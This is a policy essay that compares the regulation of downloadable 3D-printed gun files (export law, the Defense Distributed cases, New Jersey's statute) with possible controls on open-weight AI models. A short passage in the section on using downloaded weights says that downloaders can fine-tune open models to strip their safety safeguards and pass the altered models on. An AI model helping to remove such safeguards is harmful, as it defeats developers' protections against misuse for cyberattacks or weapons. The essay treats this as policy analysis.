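# What regulating downloadable gun files teaches about controlling open-weight AI

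## Gun files and model weights: what each is and what it takes to use one

A gun file is a digital design or set of machine instructions that a 3D printer or computer-controlled mill can use to make a gun or part of a gun. Model weights are the learned numbers that, with a short program to run them, make up a trained AI model. Some AI developers keep their weights on their own servers and let the public use the model only through a website or an app. Others release open-weight models, whose weights the public can download, run and modify. Governments have tried to limit the spread of gun files since 2013, so gun files are an older test case for anyone deciding what, if anything, to do about open-weight AI.

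Gun files and model weights can both be copied for almost nothing, and the publisher cannot take the copies back. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models "come with no undo button". According to van der Heide and Mensley, in *3D Printed Guns*, the files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol, reached BitTorrent within hours of a government takedown order and have stayed available ever since. BitTorrent is a network on which users pass files directly to one another, with no central host. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the United States government's telecommunications agency, notes that the French AI company Mistral chose BitTorrent for the initial release of one of its models.

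Still, a downloaded gun file or set of model weights does no harm by itself. Using one in a shooting or a cyberattack takes several more steps, each of which requires money, equipment, skill or someone else's cooperation.

### From gun file to working gun

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that has argued in court against licensing the publication of gun files, explained in 2018 how a design file becomes an object. The file describes the object's shape. A second program turns that shape into a path for a 3D printer's nozzle or a milling machine's cutter, which the machine follows. Home printers work in plastic, which is weak and melts, so a mill that cuts metal suits guns better. Neither machine makes ammunition, which the user has to buy or load with purchased gunpowder.

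Which part a person makes at home depends on law as much as on engineering. United States law treats one part, the frame or receiver that holds the firing mechanism, as the firearm itself. A dealer who sells a finished one must put a serial number on it and run a background check on the buyer. Most other parts, including barrels and slides, are sold like ordinary hardware. According to EFF, the realistic course is therefore to buy the unregulated parts, make the regulated one at home and put them together. The result is a ghost gun, a privately made gun without a serial number.

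Lothe, writing for the Middlebury Institute, used a single case to work out what a beginner has to do to make a gun from a downloaded file. In February 2024, police in Santa Rosa, California, searched a 14-year-old's home and found a 3D printer, ammunition and the printed frame of an unfinished pistol. Lothe's reconstruction has five steps: buying a printer, looking for a design, downloading it, ordering the metal parts, and printing and assembling the gun. An entry-level printer cost $200 to $300 at the time, and the metal parts cost $100 to $500. Printing took 15 to 20 hours and assembly took several more. Lothe found no effective age check at any step.

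That adds up to roughly $300 to $800 before ammunition, about what a factory pistol costs in an American gun shop. The maker saves little money but avoids the background check and the serial number.

The skill required is harder to judge. Lothe calls it minimal, but also reports that printed guns tend to jam and that makers must adjust parts until they fit. Lothe inferred the five steps largely from a police photograph. The teenager had not completed the last step, so the case is better evidence that it is easy to start making a gun than that it is easy to finish one.

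### Four kinds of home-made gun

Journalists tend to use "ghost gun" or "3D-printed gun" for several different things, and the file matters much more to some than to others.

In a fully printed gun, every part that must withstand the pressure of the shot is plastic. The Liberator is the best-known example. Such guns wear out fast. Lothe puts the life of a well-made Liberator at eight to ten shots, and van der Heide and Mensley doubt that many would last that long.

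A gun with a printed plastic frame and a factory-made metal barrel, slide and springs, which hobbyists call a hybrid, is a much more usable weapon. The gun police recovered after the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York in December 2024 was a hybrid, and surveillance video shows it malfunctioning during the attack. A few newer designs use materials from general suppliers instead of factory gun parts, which matters most in countries that license barrels as well as frames.

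Kits of unfinished parts don't require a gun file. The buyer gets a nearly complete frame or receiver, along with the other parts, and finishes it with ordinary tools. In 2018, EFF put the price of an unfinished rifle receiver at about $75, compared with about $1,700 for a computer-controlled mill that could make one from raw metal. Van der Heide and Mensley report that most of the ghost guns police seize come from kits. A rise or fall in ghost-gun seizures therefore mainly reflects changes in the number of kit guns seized, and by itself is little evidence of a change in printing.

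Some gun files are designs for conversion devices rather than whole guns. A conversion device is a small part that makes a semi-automatic gun, which fires once for each pull of the trigger, fire automatically while the shooter holds the trigger down. Using one of these files takes fewer steps, because the user already has a working gun and needs only the part.

### From downloaded weights to harmful use

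Weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model's outputs are good. They are already the working part of the model, so whoever copies them has copied the product, whereas someone with a gun file still has to manufacture the gun. Özcan and colleagues distinguish "open-weight" from "open-source" because most developers who publish weights hold back the training data or some of the code. Outsiders can therefore run and alter the model but can't rebuild it from scratch.

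They have little reason to try. Someone who downloads Mistral's Large 4, which has a trillion weights, doesn't have to train it. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that training took about two months on 4,000 high-end Nvidia chips, or nearly six million chip-hours. Mistral gave away the trained weights in October 2026.

Even top-end open-weight models are easy to obtain. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, the main hosting site for open-weight models, has the few lines of code needed to load it. A user's notes on Moonshot AI's page for the previous version, Kimi K3, which is the same size, put the download at about 1.56 terabytes. Downloading that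 much would take about a day and a half on a home connection of 100 megabits per second, whereas a gun file is small enough to email.

Running the model is harder because it takes so much memory. Kimi K3 consists largely of 896 sub-networks, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each fragment of text it processes, so only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights are in use at a time. But the next fragment may need different experts, so the machine normally keeps all of them loaded. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a technical guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips or eight comparable ones from AMD. The model barely fits on the B300 server, and it needs at least 16 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which have less memory.

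Very few private individuals own such a server, but anyone with a credit card and a willing supplier can rent one. Hyperstack, which rents them out, describes a run in July 2026 in which Kimi K3 was ready to use eleven minutes after the software started. The chips don't have to be American either. TechNode notes that Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own Ascend systems.

Other current models can run on less hardware. Amazon (2026) released Ergo on December 1. It has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). The software directory TrustList's *Ergo* entry lists downloads from 626 gigabytes to 2.22 terabytes, depending on how precisely the file stores each number. The smallest would take up a little over a quarter of the memory in an eight-chip B300 server. Google's Gemma 4 26B is far smaller, with 26 billion weights.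 Compressed, it comes to about 14 gigabytes and fits on one 16-gigabyte consumer graphics card, according to GMI Cloud's *which gpu clouds support kimi k2 and the latest open source llms*, a vendor's guide, so a gaming PC can run it.

A model's size therefore determines who else is involved in running it. The owner of a gaming PC can run a small model without anyone else's knowledge or help. Large or heavily used models, as NTIA points out, are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where the user relies on a supplier that has records.

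A downloader can then modify the model. Developers usually build in safeguards, which are training or filters that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Mistral reports that Large 4, as released, refuses an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests across three sets of test prompts. But a downloader can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on new data, for a small fraction of the original cost. NTIA warns that malicious users can remove safeguards this way and then pass the altered model on. Özcan and colleagues point out that users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Users of closed models sometimes get round safeguards too, but the developer can monitor their requests and close accounts, whereas a developer that publishes weights can't see what downloaders ask for.

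What the user needs after that depends on the kind of harm. For a biological or chemical weapon, the model can supply only information and advice. Somebody still has to produce the pathogen or toxin, which according to NTIA takes expertise, laboratory equipment and materials that may be hard to get. A cyberattack requires far less. The attacker needs a vulnerable target and a connection to it, and the code or deceptive email that the model writes may be most of the attack. Causing harm with a model can therefore take more steps than making a gun from a file, or far fewer.

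### Uplift, control points and substitution

Marginal uplift is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm with a given file or model, compared with what that person could already get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone has a 2 in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack using search engines and older models, and a 3 in 1,000 chance using a new model. The uplift is 1 in 1,000, no matter how alarming the new model's answers look. Uplift also differs from person to person. An adult who can pass a background check and buy a gun gains little from a printed frame, while a 14-year-old gains a lot if the printed gun works.

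How much risk an open-weight model adds depends on what counts as already available. NTIA compares the model with three things: closed models, other technology such as search engines, and open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The third comparison makes sense for a government choosing a rule, since a rule can do little about copies already in circulation. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so a long run of releases could add a great deal of risk even though each one is judged to add only a little. NTIA recognizes part of this problem and says that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to publish another.

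A control point is anything between the file and the harm, such as a host, a machine, a part or a material, where someone can enforce a rule. The table lists the main possible control points for gun files and for model weights, whether or not any government has tried them.

| Control point | Gun file | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Designers, file repositories, search engines | Developers, hosting sites such as Hugging Face |
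| Machine | Makers and sellers of 3D printers and mills | Chip makers and cloud companies for large models; for small ones, any seller of graphics cards |
| Modification | People who alter designs and share them again | People who fine-tune models and share them again |
| Parts and materials | Sellers of barrels, slides, kits and ammunition | Suppliers of laboratory materials and equipment for a biological or chemical weapon; for a cyberattack, almost nothing |
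| Final act | Possession, sale or use of the gun | The attack itself, and the defences of its target |

Substitution weakens enforcement at any of these points, because people can switch to another source, design or weapon when a rule restricts their first choice. Someone who can't find a file on one site may find it on another. Someone who can't buy a kit may print a frame, and someone who can't get a suitable printer may mill a frame or buy a stolen gun. How much a rule achieves depends on how much worse, slower or more expensive the second choice is.

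An AI model that is withdrawn can have a very close substitute. If Moonshot AI withdrew Kimi K3.1 Pro, people with copies would keep them, and a programmer without one could download Ergo. Ergo scored 65.4 to K3.1 Pro's 58.6 on Amazon's in-house coding test, but K3.1 Pro led 77.9 to 74.2 on DeepSWE, another coding test that Amazon ran.

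## Export law and the Liberator files, 2013 to 2021

The United States government first acted against gun files under a 1976 law on arms exports. Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by a law student named Cody Wilson, started posting files for gun parts in December 2012 and added the Liberator in early May 2013. On May 8 the State Department sent the group a letter telling it to take the files down, and it did.

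People had already downloaded the Liberator file more than 100,000 times, according to O'Shaughnessy's law-journal history, *3-D Printed Firearms*. A judge in the litigation that followed quoted a figure of "hundreds of thousands". Neither figure shows how many different people downloaded the files, how many of them lived abroad, or how many printed a gun. But a few hundred copies would have been enough to keep the files in circulation. More than three years later, they were all still on sites such as The Pirate Bay, according to *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), a decision of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas.

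The State Department wrote to Defense Distributed that it "may have released" controlled data without permission, and told the group to treat the files as controlled until the department ruled on them. Defense Distributed applied for rulings on June 21, 2013. Under the department's regulations, an applicant should get a preliminary answer within ten working days, and can ask for faster handling if there is no final answer after 45 days. Defense Distributed waited nearly two years and got its answer only after it had sued. According to Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, the department found that six of the original files were subject to control. Violators risked fines of more than $1 million and, for deliberate violations, up to 20 years in prison, so the letter was in effect a ban until the department ruled.

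### Why posting a file can count as an export

The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which require the department's approval to export anything on the Munitions List. In 2013 the list included ordinary rifles and pistols, along with "technical data" about them, such as blueprints, plans and instructions. ITAR defined "export" to include disclosing technical data to a foreign person, "whether in the United States or abroad", so an engineer in Austin who showed a controlled drawing to a visiting French colleague had exported it. Because foreigners can open a public website, the department concluded that posting a controlled file on one was also an export.

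ITAR exempts information in the public domain, such as material in bookshops and libraries. But the State Department read this exemption to cover only what was already public, so anyone publishing new technical data needed approval first. That reading was not obvious. In 2015 the department proposed adding internet posting to the definition of "export", and it had not adopted the change when the Fifth Circuit ruled. The dissenting judge noted that in nearly forty years of munitions controls, the department had never before enforced them against files on the internet.

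The State Department could act without a new statute because the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 authorizes the president to decide which items are "defense articles" and to regulate their export. The department has exercised that authority on the president's behalf since 1977. The Act doesn't define "export". In 1989 Congress barred courts from reviewing the designation of an item as a defense article.

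Defense Distributed later argued that officials had exceeded their powers. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2015), Judge Robert Pitman of the Western District of Texas disagreed. He pointed out that Congress had told officials to consider whether an export might start or worsen a conflict, and that the group's stated purpose was to spread gun-making knowledge globally.

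In April 2015 the State Department decided that Defense Distributed's Ghost Gunner, a desktop milling machine, was not subject to ITAR, and neither was the software that runs it. It did apply ITAR to the files for milling a rifle receiver on the machine.

### The lawsuit and the settlement

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued in April 2015. They called the approval requirement a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before publication, and asked for an injunction that would let them post files while the case went on. Judge Pitman refused, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal two to one.

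The majority compared the harm from two possible mistakes. If the court refused the injunction and Defense Distributed later won, the group would have lost its rights for a few years. If the court granted it and the government later won, files posted in the meantime would stay online "essentially forever", and the damage to national security would be permanent. The majority therefore refused the injunction without deciding whether gun files are protected speech.

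Defense Distributed objected that the Liberator files were already online. The majority answered that the group also wanted to post new files, including ones for milling rifle receivers. That is a reason to restrict unreleased files, but it gives little reason to keep the Liberator off Defense Distributed's own site when anyone could get it from The Pirate Bay. The dissenting judge added that the world was already awash with small arms. The majority replied that the world was "not yet awash with the ability to make untraceable firearms anywhere" with almost no skill. Both sides were guessing, without data, about how many people would use the files.

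The Trump administration at first defended the controls. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2017) opposed Supreme Court review of the Fifth Circuit's decision. In April 2018 the administration asked the Texas court to dismiss the case, warning that weapons could end up beyond the reach of American law. Later that month it reached a tentative settlement that gave Defense Distributed nearly everything the group had asked for. The State Department agreed to propose a rule taking the files off the Munitions List, to suspend the control on them while it worked on the rule, and to send the group a letter approving the files for unlimited release. It carried out the last two promises on July 27, 2018.

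The government did not explain the change in the settlement. In court, it later relied on a Defense Department finding that the guns and files gave the United States no "critical military or intelligence advantage" and were already easy to get. That finding did not address the State Department's 2015 argument that people could use plastic guns that metal detectors miss for assassinations and attacks on aircraft. A crude plastic pistol's lack of value to the American military has no bearing on whether an assassin could get one past a checkpoint.

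Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Seattle on July 30, and eleven more states soon joined them. Judge Robert Lasnik suspended the State Department's action the next day and extended the order on August 27 in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2018). Defense Distributed had announced an August 1 release, but it later told the court that it had posted the files as soon as it got the letter. It had taken them down by July 31, after New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue under state law, so the files had been openly available for four days at most. Export law doesn't apply when one American mails a file to another inside the country, and from August to November the group sold the files by mail on USB drives and memory cards.

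Lasnik struck down the suspension and the letter in November 2019, in *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019), a Western District of Washington case. He wrote that because the department had once found the files dangerous, it "must do more than simply announce a contrary position", in a passage that the Washington State Attorney General's Office quoted. He objected to how the department had changed its position, and left it free to release the files if it followed the proper steps and gave reasons.

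### The move to the Commerce Department

By then the State Department was close to finishing the permanent rule. *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2020), published on January 23, removed most non-automatic and semi-automatic guns from the Munitions List. When the rule took effect on March 9, control of their export passed to the Commerce Department, which runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR apply to commercial goods, goods with both civilian and military uses, and some less sensitive military items.

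Commerce originally planned to apply its existing rules to gun files after the transfer. Those rules lift export controls from any file posted on a public website, so posting a gun file would have freed it from control. Commerce received nearly 3,000 comments on the proposal, many from people worried about printed guns. *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), the final rule from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, added an exception for certain gun files, 15 CFR 734.7(c).

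The exception didn't satisfy twenty-two states and the District of Columbia, which sued on the day the rules came out. They argued that the transfer "would effectively deregulate" gun files, according to *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key*, an analysis by the gun-control group Everytown. On March 6, 2020, three days before the rules took effect, another Seattle judge, Richard Jones, blocked the part of the State Department's rule that covered gun files. He mainly faulted how Commerce had added its exception. For more than a year, Commerce controlled the export of an ordinary rifle while the State Department still controlled the export of the file for printing its receiver.

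A divided appeals court ended that arrangement in April 2021. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), the Ninth Circuit majority held that the law barring courts from reviewing the designation of defense articles also bars them from reviewing removals. It held that courts could not review Commerce's decision either, because Congress had exempted the department's export-control work from the statute people normally use to challenge agency rules. The dissenting judge would have kept the injunction and objected that the new system would escape proper oversight. The ruling took effect on May 26, 2021, and gun files moved from ITAR to the EAR that day, as Commerce announced in the Federal Register (*Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles*, 2021).

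### What 15 CFR 734.7(c) covers

*§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online text of the regulations (the eCFR), begins with the general rule, known as the published-information exclusion. Unclassified technology or software is outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example through a library, an open conference or a public website. Posting a file publicly online therefore normally ends EAR control, whereas the State Department read ITAR as requiring approval for such a posting because foreigners could see the file. The exclusion applies to software in general, so it also matters for model weights that a developer posts online.

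Paragraph (c) is an exception to the exclusion. A gun file remains subject to the EAR after posting if it meets three conditions:

- It is for producing a complete firearm, or a frame or receiver.
- Someone has made it available by posting it on the internet.
- It is in an electronic format ready for insertion into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled mill or similar equipment. The regulation gives two examples: AMF, a 3D-printing format, and G-code, the instructions that drive the machine.

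The third condition seemed to leave a large gap, because most designers share design files rather than machine instructions. Commerce closed most of it with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021), which treat a design file as covered if software can turn it into machine instructions with "no or minimal additional information or manipulation" by the user. That seems to cover most files a hobbyist would want, since the conversion is usually automatic. Sketches and written descriptions are still not covered. But the FAQs are guidance, and a court could read the regulation more narrowly.

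Commerce limited the exception to frames, receivers and complete guns to match the part that federal law treats as the firearm. A file for a barrel or a slide alone is therefore published information once it is online. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2024) amended the wording, which now cites the current control numbers for rifles and pistols but not those for complete shotguns. Commerce said in 2020 that conversion devices would stay on the Munitions List, so files for them should still be under ITAR.

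The table shows how Commerce treats common ways of sharing files for the guns it controls.

| Act | Position under the EAR |
|---|---|
| Posting a ready-to-use file for a frame, receiver or complete gun on an open website | Needs a licence, which Commerce refuses as a matter of policy |
| Reposting such a file when copies are already online | The same |
| Posting a file for a barrel or slide alone | No licence needed |
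| Emailing a frame file to a foreigner | Needs a licence, except for Canadians in the United States or Canada |
| Sending gun designs privately to a factory in Germany | Needs a licence |
| Giving or mailing a file to another American inside the United States | No licence needed |
| Publishing gun-making information in a book or magazine | No licence needed |

Commerce departs furthest from the ordinary rule in how it treats reposting. Most software stops being export-controlled once anyone publishes it, but these gun files stay controlled no matter how often people have already downloaded them. Even if Commerce licensed one publisher to post a file, everyone else would need a separate licence to repost it.

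The exception changes very little inside the country. Americans may design gun files, discuss them and exchange them by hand or by mail, as long as they don't release them to a foreigner. Other federal laws and the states, rather than Commerce, determine who may print a gun at home, and some states have their own rules on gun files.

### How Defense Distributed screens downloaders

A publisher can comply with the rule by restricting who downloads a covered file. Commerce presumes that anyone who posts such a file is releasing it to the whole world. To overcome that presumption, the publisher must have what Commerce calls positive knowledge that everyone who downloads the file is in the United States or Canada, is not a national of any other country, and is not on a government list of barred persons. Permanent residents of the United States can also qualify. The publisher must do more to check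 than ask visitors to tick a box.

Defense Distributed resumed distributing files through its website in 2020, this time with screening. According to the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), it sends files by encrypted transfer and turns away visitors it considers ineligible, including everyone outside the United States, as well as people in New Jersey and residents of that state who have no federal firearms licence.

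The court took this description from Defense Distributed's own complaint, which judges have to accept as true at that stage of a case. It didn't examine how the group checks visitors' locations and identities, or how often those checks fail. The exclusions listed in the complaint are mostly based on location, but Commerce's rules also cover nationality, so it isn't clear whether a foreign student in Ohio could pass the screening. Screening also can't stop an approved customer from sharing the file. Sending it to a foreigner would be an unlicensed export, but the authorities could act only if they found out.

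### What export control delayed

The clearest effect of export law was to keep Defense Distributed from posting controlled files openly from May 2013 to July 2018. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit reported that the group had posted nothing new since the State Department's letter, although it had more files ready. Foreigners had to wait for those designs or get them elsewhere, while Americans who bought a Ghost Gunner could already use the group's files for milling rifle receivers.

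The controls didn't remove the Liberator from circulation, and they did little about other publishers. EFF complained in 2018 that the government had enforced its system against Defense Distributed while other groups published similar designs, and that gun files were available from several places inside and outside the United States. EFF was arguing about free speech, but if it was right about the facts, they also give reason to doubt that the policy limited access much. The government's case consisted of forecasts about terrorists, assassins and embargoed countries. These may have been reasonable, but the courts never had to test them against evidence that the delay had stopped anyone from making a gun.

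Export law was also poorly suited to much of what worried the policy's defenders. The states that sued in 2018 were mainly concerned about crime at home and guns their own residents could make without a background check. But the Fifth Circuit had already observed that a site open only to United States citizens would unquestionably be legal. Restricting open posting made the files less convenient for Americans to get only as a side effect of keeping them from foreigners. Once Defense Distributed could screen its visitors, it could supply most Americans again.

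The 2018 reversal was possible because the original control rested on executive discretion. Congress had never voted to restrict gun files. Officials had restricted them by interpreting an old law, and their successors could drop the restriction the same way. The Arms Export Control Act requires only that the president notify congressional committees 30 days before permanently removing an item from the Munitions List. Defense Distributed had lost in both courts that considered its request for an injunction before it won the reversal in a settlement.

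The states' lawsuits kept gun files under ITAR for almost three more years, and Commerce acknowledged that it had taken the states' concerns into account when it wrote its exception. Without the public comments and the lawsuits, gun files might well have ended up with no export control.

Everytown's *Urgent State Department Action to Prevent Publication of 3D-Printed Firearms Files* (2021), published days after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, urged President Biden's State Department to return the files to the Munitions List before the ruling took effect, but the department let the transfer go ahead. The shift continued in July 2026, when the Commerce Department (2026) published a rule to take over export control of certain silencers from the State Department, with a main effective date of November 20. Paragraph (c) was still in the regulations in August 2026, but it depends on the same kind of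 discretion as the control it replaced. Commerce could repeal it with another rule, and if other courts follow the Ninth Circuit, the states would have little chance of getting a judge to review the decision.

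## New Jersey's ban on sharing gun files and the question whether code is speech

Export law does not stop Americans from sharing gun files with each other inside the country. In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to share them with anyone in the state who is not licensed to manufacture guns. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation have fought the law in court ever since, arguing that a gun file is speech, and have now asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. A ruling could also affect AI, because a government that restricts the publication of model weights will face much the same argument.

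### What the 2018 statute bans

Section 2C:39-9(l)(2) of New Jersey's statutes makes it an offence to distribute certain digital gun files "by any means" to a person in New Jersey who isn't registered or licensed under state law as a gun manufacturer. It covers computer-aided design files, and other code or instructions in the form of a digital model, that someone could use to program a 3D printer to make a firearm, receiver, magazine or component. The statute's preceding paragraph bans unlicensed people from printing such guns and parts.

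The statute defines "distribute" very broadly. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026), the plaintiffs' request for Supreme Court review, reproduces the definition, which includes lending, displaying, sharing, advertising and offering a file, whether or not anyone pays. The statute therefore treats a hobbyist who emails a file to an unlicensed friend in Newark the same way it treats a website. It also defines a 3D printer broadly, as any computer-driven machine that can produce a solid object from a digital model, which would seem to include a computer-controlled mill.

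The offence is now a crime of the second degree. A 2022 law raised some gun-manufacturing crimes to that level from the less serious third degree, according to the New Jersey State Library's *Upgrades certain crimes related to manufacturing firearms* (2022).

New Jersey's offence covers more than Commerce's export rule. It includes files for magazines and components, so sending an unlicensed person in Newark a file for a pistol slide is a crime. The offence has no exception for files already online.

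Blackman and Flores, who represent the plaintiffs, argue that New Jersey wrote the law specifically to stop Defense Distributed. They point to the signing ceremony, where the state's attorney general named Cody Wilson and warned, "we will come after you". Courts tend to be suspicious of laws aimed at one speaker, but no court has yet ruled on whether this one was.

### The Third Circuit's ruling

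Courts spent years deciding where the lawsuit should be heard. A Texas judge sent the claims against New Jersey's attorney general to New Jersey in April 2021. The Fifth Circuit held a year later that this was a mistake and had the Texas court ask for the case back, but the New Jersey court refused three times. In September 2023, the New Jersey court dismissed the complaint. It told the plaintiffs what facts it needed about their files and gave them a chance to add those facts, but they declined and appealed.

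On February 12, 2026, three judges of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, unanimously upheld the dismissal. The plaintiffs' Second Amendment claim failed because their complaint didn't name anyone who had tried to print a gun and been stopped by the law.

The challengers had also argued that the statute was too vague to obey. A file that "may be used" by one programmer can be useless to another, they said, so a publisher can't know which files the law covers. The Third Circuit answered that the law applies only to certain kinds of file, which excludes most code. Within those kinds, the test is whether the file can program a printer to make a gun or gun part, whatever the recipient's skill. Juries often decide technical questions like that, and they must acquit if the evidence leaves a reasonable doubt.

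That reasoning works because a file for a receiver has one obvious use, which is to make a receiver. A law against distributing any AI model that "may be used" for a cyberattack would be far harder to defend on the same grounds, since almost any model that can write software might qualify. Legislators would need a narrower description, perhaps based on a model's score on a specified test.

### Why some code falls outside the First Amendment

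The free-speech claim raised two questions. A court first asks whether the First Amendment covers the activity. If it does, the court then asks whether the Amendment protects that activity against the particular law, and in many cases it does not. The Third Circuit addressed only the first question.

The plaintiffs argued that all computer code is speech. The court agreed that code can be speech but held that "coverage cannot be assumed because code is inherently functional". Anyone who invokes the First Amendment has to show that the restricted use of the code involves communicating ideas, and code with no expressive purpose or use is not covered.

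The judges borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Kicking someone in the shins is an excellent way to convey the concept of shin-kicking, but there is no constitutional right to do it. Likewise, they wrote, a law against distributing ransomware doesn't violate the First Amendment merely because a programmer wrote the ransomware. They also cited an older case in which another court distinguished a book on mushrooms, which it considered thought and expression, from an aeronautical chart. The court considered the chart a technical tool, more like a compass, even though it is full of information.

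To decide where a given piece of code falls, a court in the Third Circuit must now consider five factors:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is in a form that people can read
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what
- what it is for
- what, if anything, it communicates.

The court didn't rank these factors or explain how to proceed when they conflict, so trial judges will have a good deal of latitude.

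The court didn't apply them to gun files either, because the complaint gave too little detail about the files. The plaintiffs had listed file formats without identifying which files were designs, which were ready to print, or what each contained. They mentioned "files concerning" the Liberator, but that could have meant a history of the pistol, which the statute doesn't cover. They also asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, which the judges treated as a conclusion without supporting facts.

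It therefore remains undecided whether the First Amendment covers gun files and whether it protects them from New Jersey's law. *Is Code Protected Speech?*, von Sohsten's law-journal post on the ruling, notes that no federal court has settled the matter. The post adds that in 2018 a State Department spokesman confirmed that the Justice Department had advised settling with Defense Distributed because the government would probably have lost on First Amendment grounds.

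Each side has described the ruling in its own favor. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* (2026) overstates it, at least in the title, since the court found only that this complaint hadn't shown a barrier. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the ruling to "legal technicalities" and perceived gaps in the facts. That is more accurate, but the plaintiffs had turned down an invitation to fill the gaps. The requirement to plead such facts is also a substantive rule, and it will make restrictions on code harder to challenge anywhere in the Third Circuit.

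### Bernstein, Junger and Corley

The idea that code is speech comes largely from three appeals-court decisions issued between 1999 and 2001. Programmers write and read source code, which is translated into object code for a computer to run.

In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit sided with a professor who wanted to publish the source code for an encryption algorithm without first getting an export licence. As the Third Circuit recounts it, the majority relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to state ideas precisely, test hypotheses and review one another's work. It expressed no view on object code because it had no evidence that anyone used such code expressively. A dissenting judge called encryption source code a building tool. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so the opinion isn't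 binding.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) involved another professor and the same export rules. The Sixth Circuit went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code, whether or not a particular program has an expressive use. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court said a program's function would matter when a court examined the government's reasons for regulating it. It sent the case back for that examination and didn't decide whether the export rules were valid.

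The third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), was about a program that decrypted DVDs. The defendant had posted both its source code and its object code. According to the Second Circuit, whether the First Amendment applies depends on the audience. It never applies when a programmer communicates with a computer, but it sometimes applies when the programmer communicates with an ordinary user. It presumably covers code that one programmer sends to another, in either form, because the recipient can learn from it.

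The defendant in *Corley* still lost. After finding that the First Amendment covered the program's code, the Second Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny, which broadly requires the government to show that its law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. The ban on distributing the program passed this test because it targeted the code's ability to decrypt DVDs.

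So a publisher of gun files could persuade a court that the First Amendment covers the files and still go to prison. But coverage would require New Jersey to defend its law with reasons and probably evidence, which it hasn't had to do so far.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

Blackman and Flores argue that the Third Circuit has created a split among the appeals courts, which is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes a case. They say the Sixth Circuit considers a program's function after deciding that the First Amendment applies, whereas the Third Circuit uses function as a reason to demand more proof before deciding that the Amendment applies. They add that the D.C. Circuit, in *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), said every appeals court to consider the issue had agreed that code is speech. However, nobody in *Green* had disputed the point.

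The Third Circuit's decision conflicts with *Junger* because it rejected the comparison of code to a musical score, on the ground that a score can't carry out a purely inexpressive task just by existing. The conflict with *Corley* is much weaker, because the Second Circuit had itself put communication with a computer outside the First Amendment. The plaintiffs might not have won even under *Junger*, which was about source code, because a file describing the shape of a receiver may not be source code. In their complaint, the plaintiffs themselves called the files "mere information stores" that don't run by themselves.

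The new test has already influenced a court outside the Third Circuit. Blackman and Flores report that on February 27, 2026, a federal judge in Florida called the test persuasive but denied a gun-file publisher temporary relief because the pleadings didn't contain enough facts to apply the five factors. CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in the same case, names San Francisco's city attorney and California's attorney general as defendants.

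The plaintiffs filed their petition on August 10, 2026, after the Third Circuit had refused a rehearing. The Supreme Court's docket for No. 26-184, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that New Jersey first waived its right to respond. The Court requested a response on September 24, and the state filed its brief in opposition on November 25. The docket showed no later order as of December 2. The request suggests that at least one justice wanted to consider the petition more closely, but the Court denies most petitions even after requesting a response. It could also hear only the petition's other question, about the transfer from Texas, and not decide whether code is speech.

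### What other states chose in 2026

While the case was under way, New Jersey added a second offence and other states considered offences of their own.

| Law | Conduct involving files | Penalty for a first violation | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, 2018 statute | Distributing a file to an unlicensed person in the state | Second-degree crime | In force |
| New Jersey, A4975 | Possessing a file with intent to make a gun or part | Fourth-degree crime: up to 18 months in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both | Signed January 12 |
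| Washington, HB 2320 | Distributing a file to an unlicensed person, or possessing one with intent to distribute it that way or to make a gun | $500 civil penalty | In force since March 24 |
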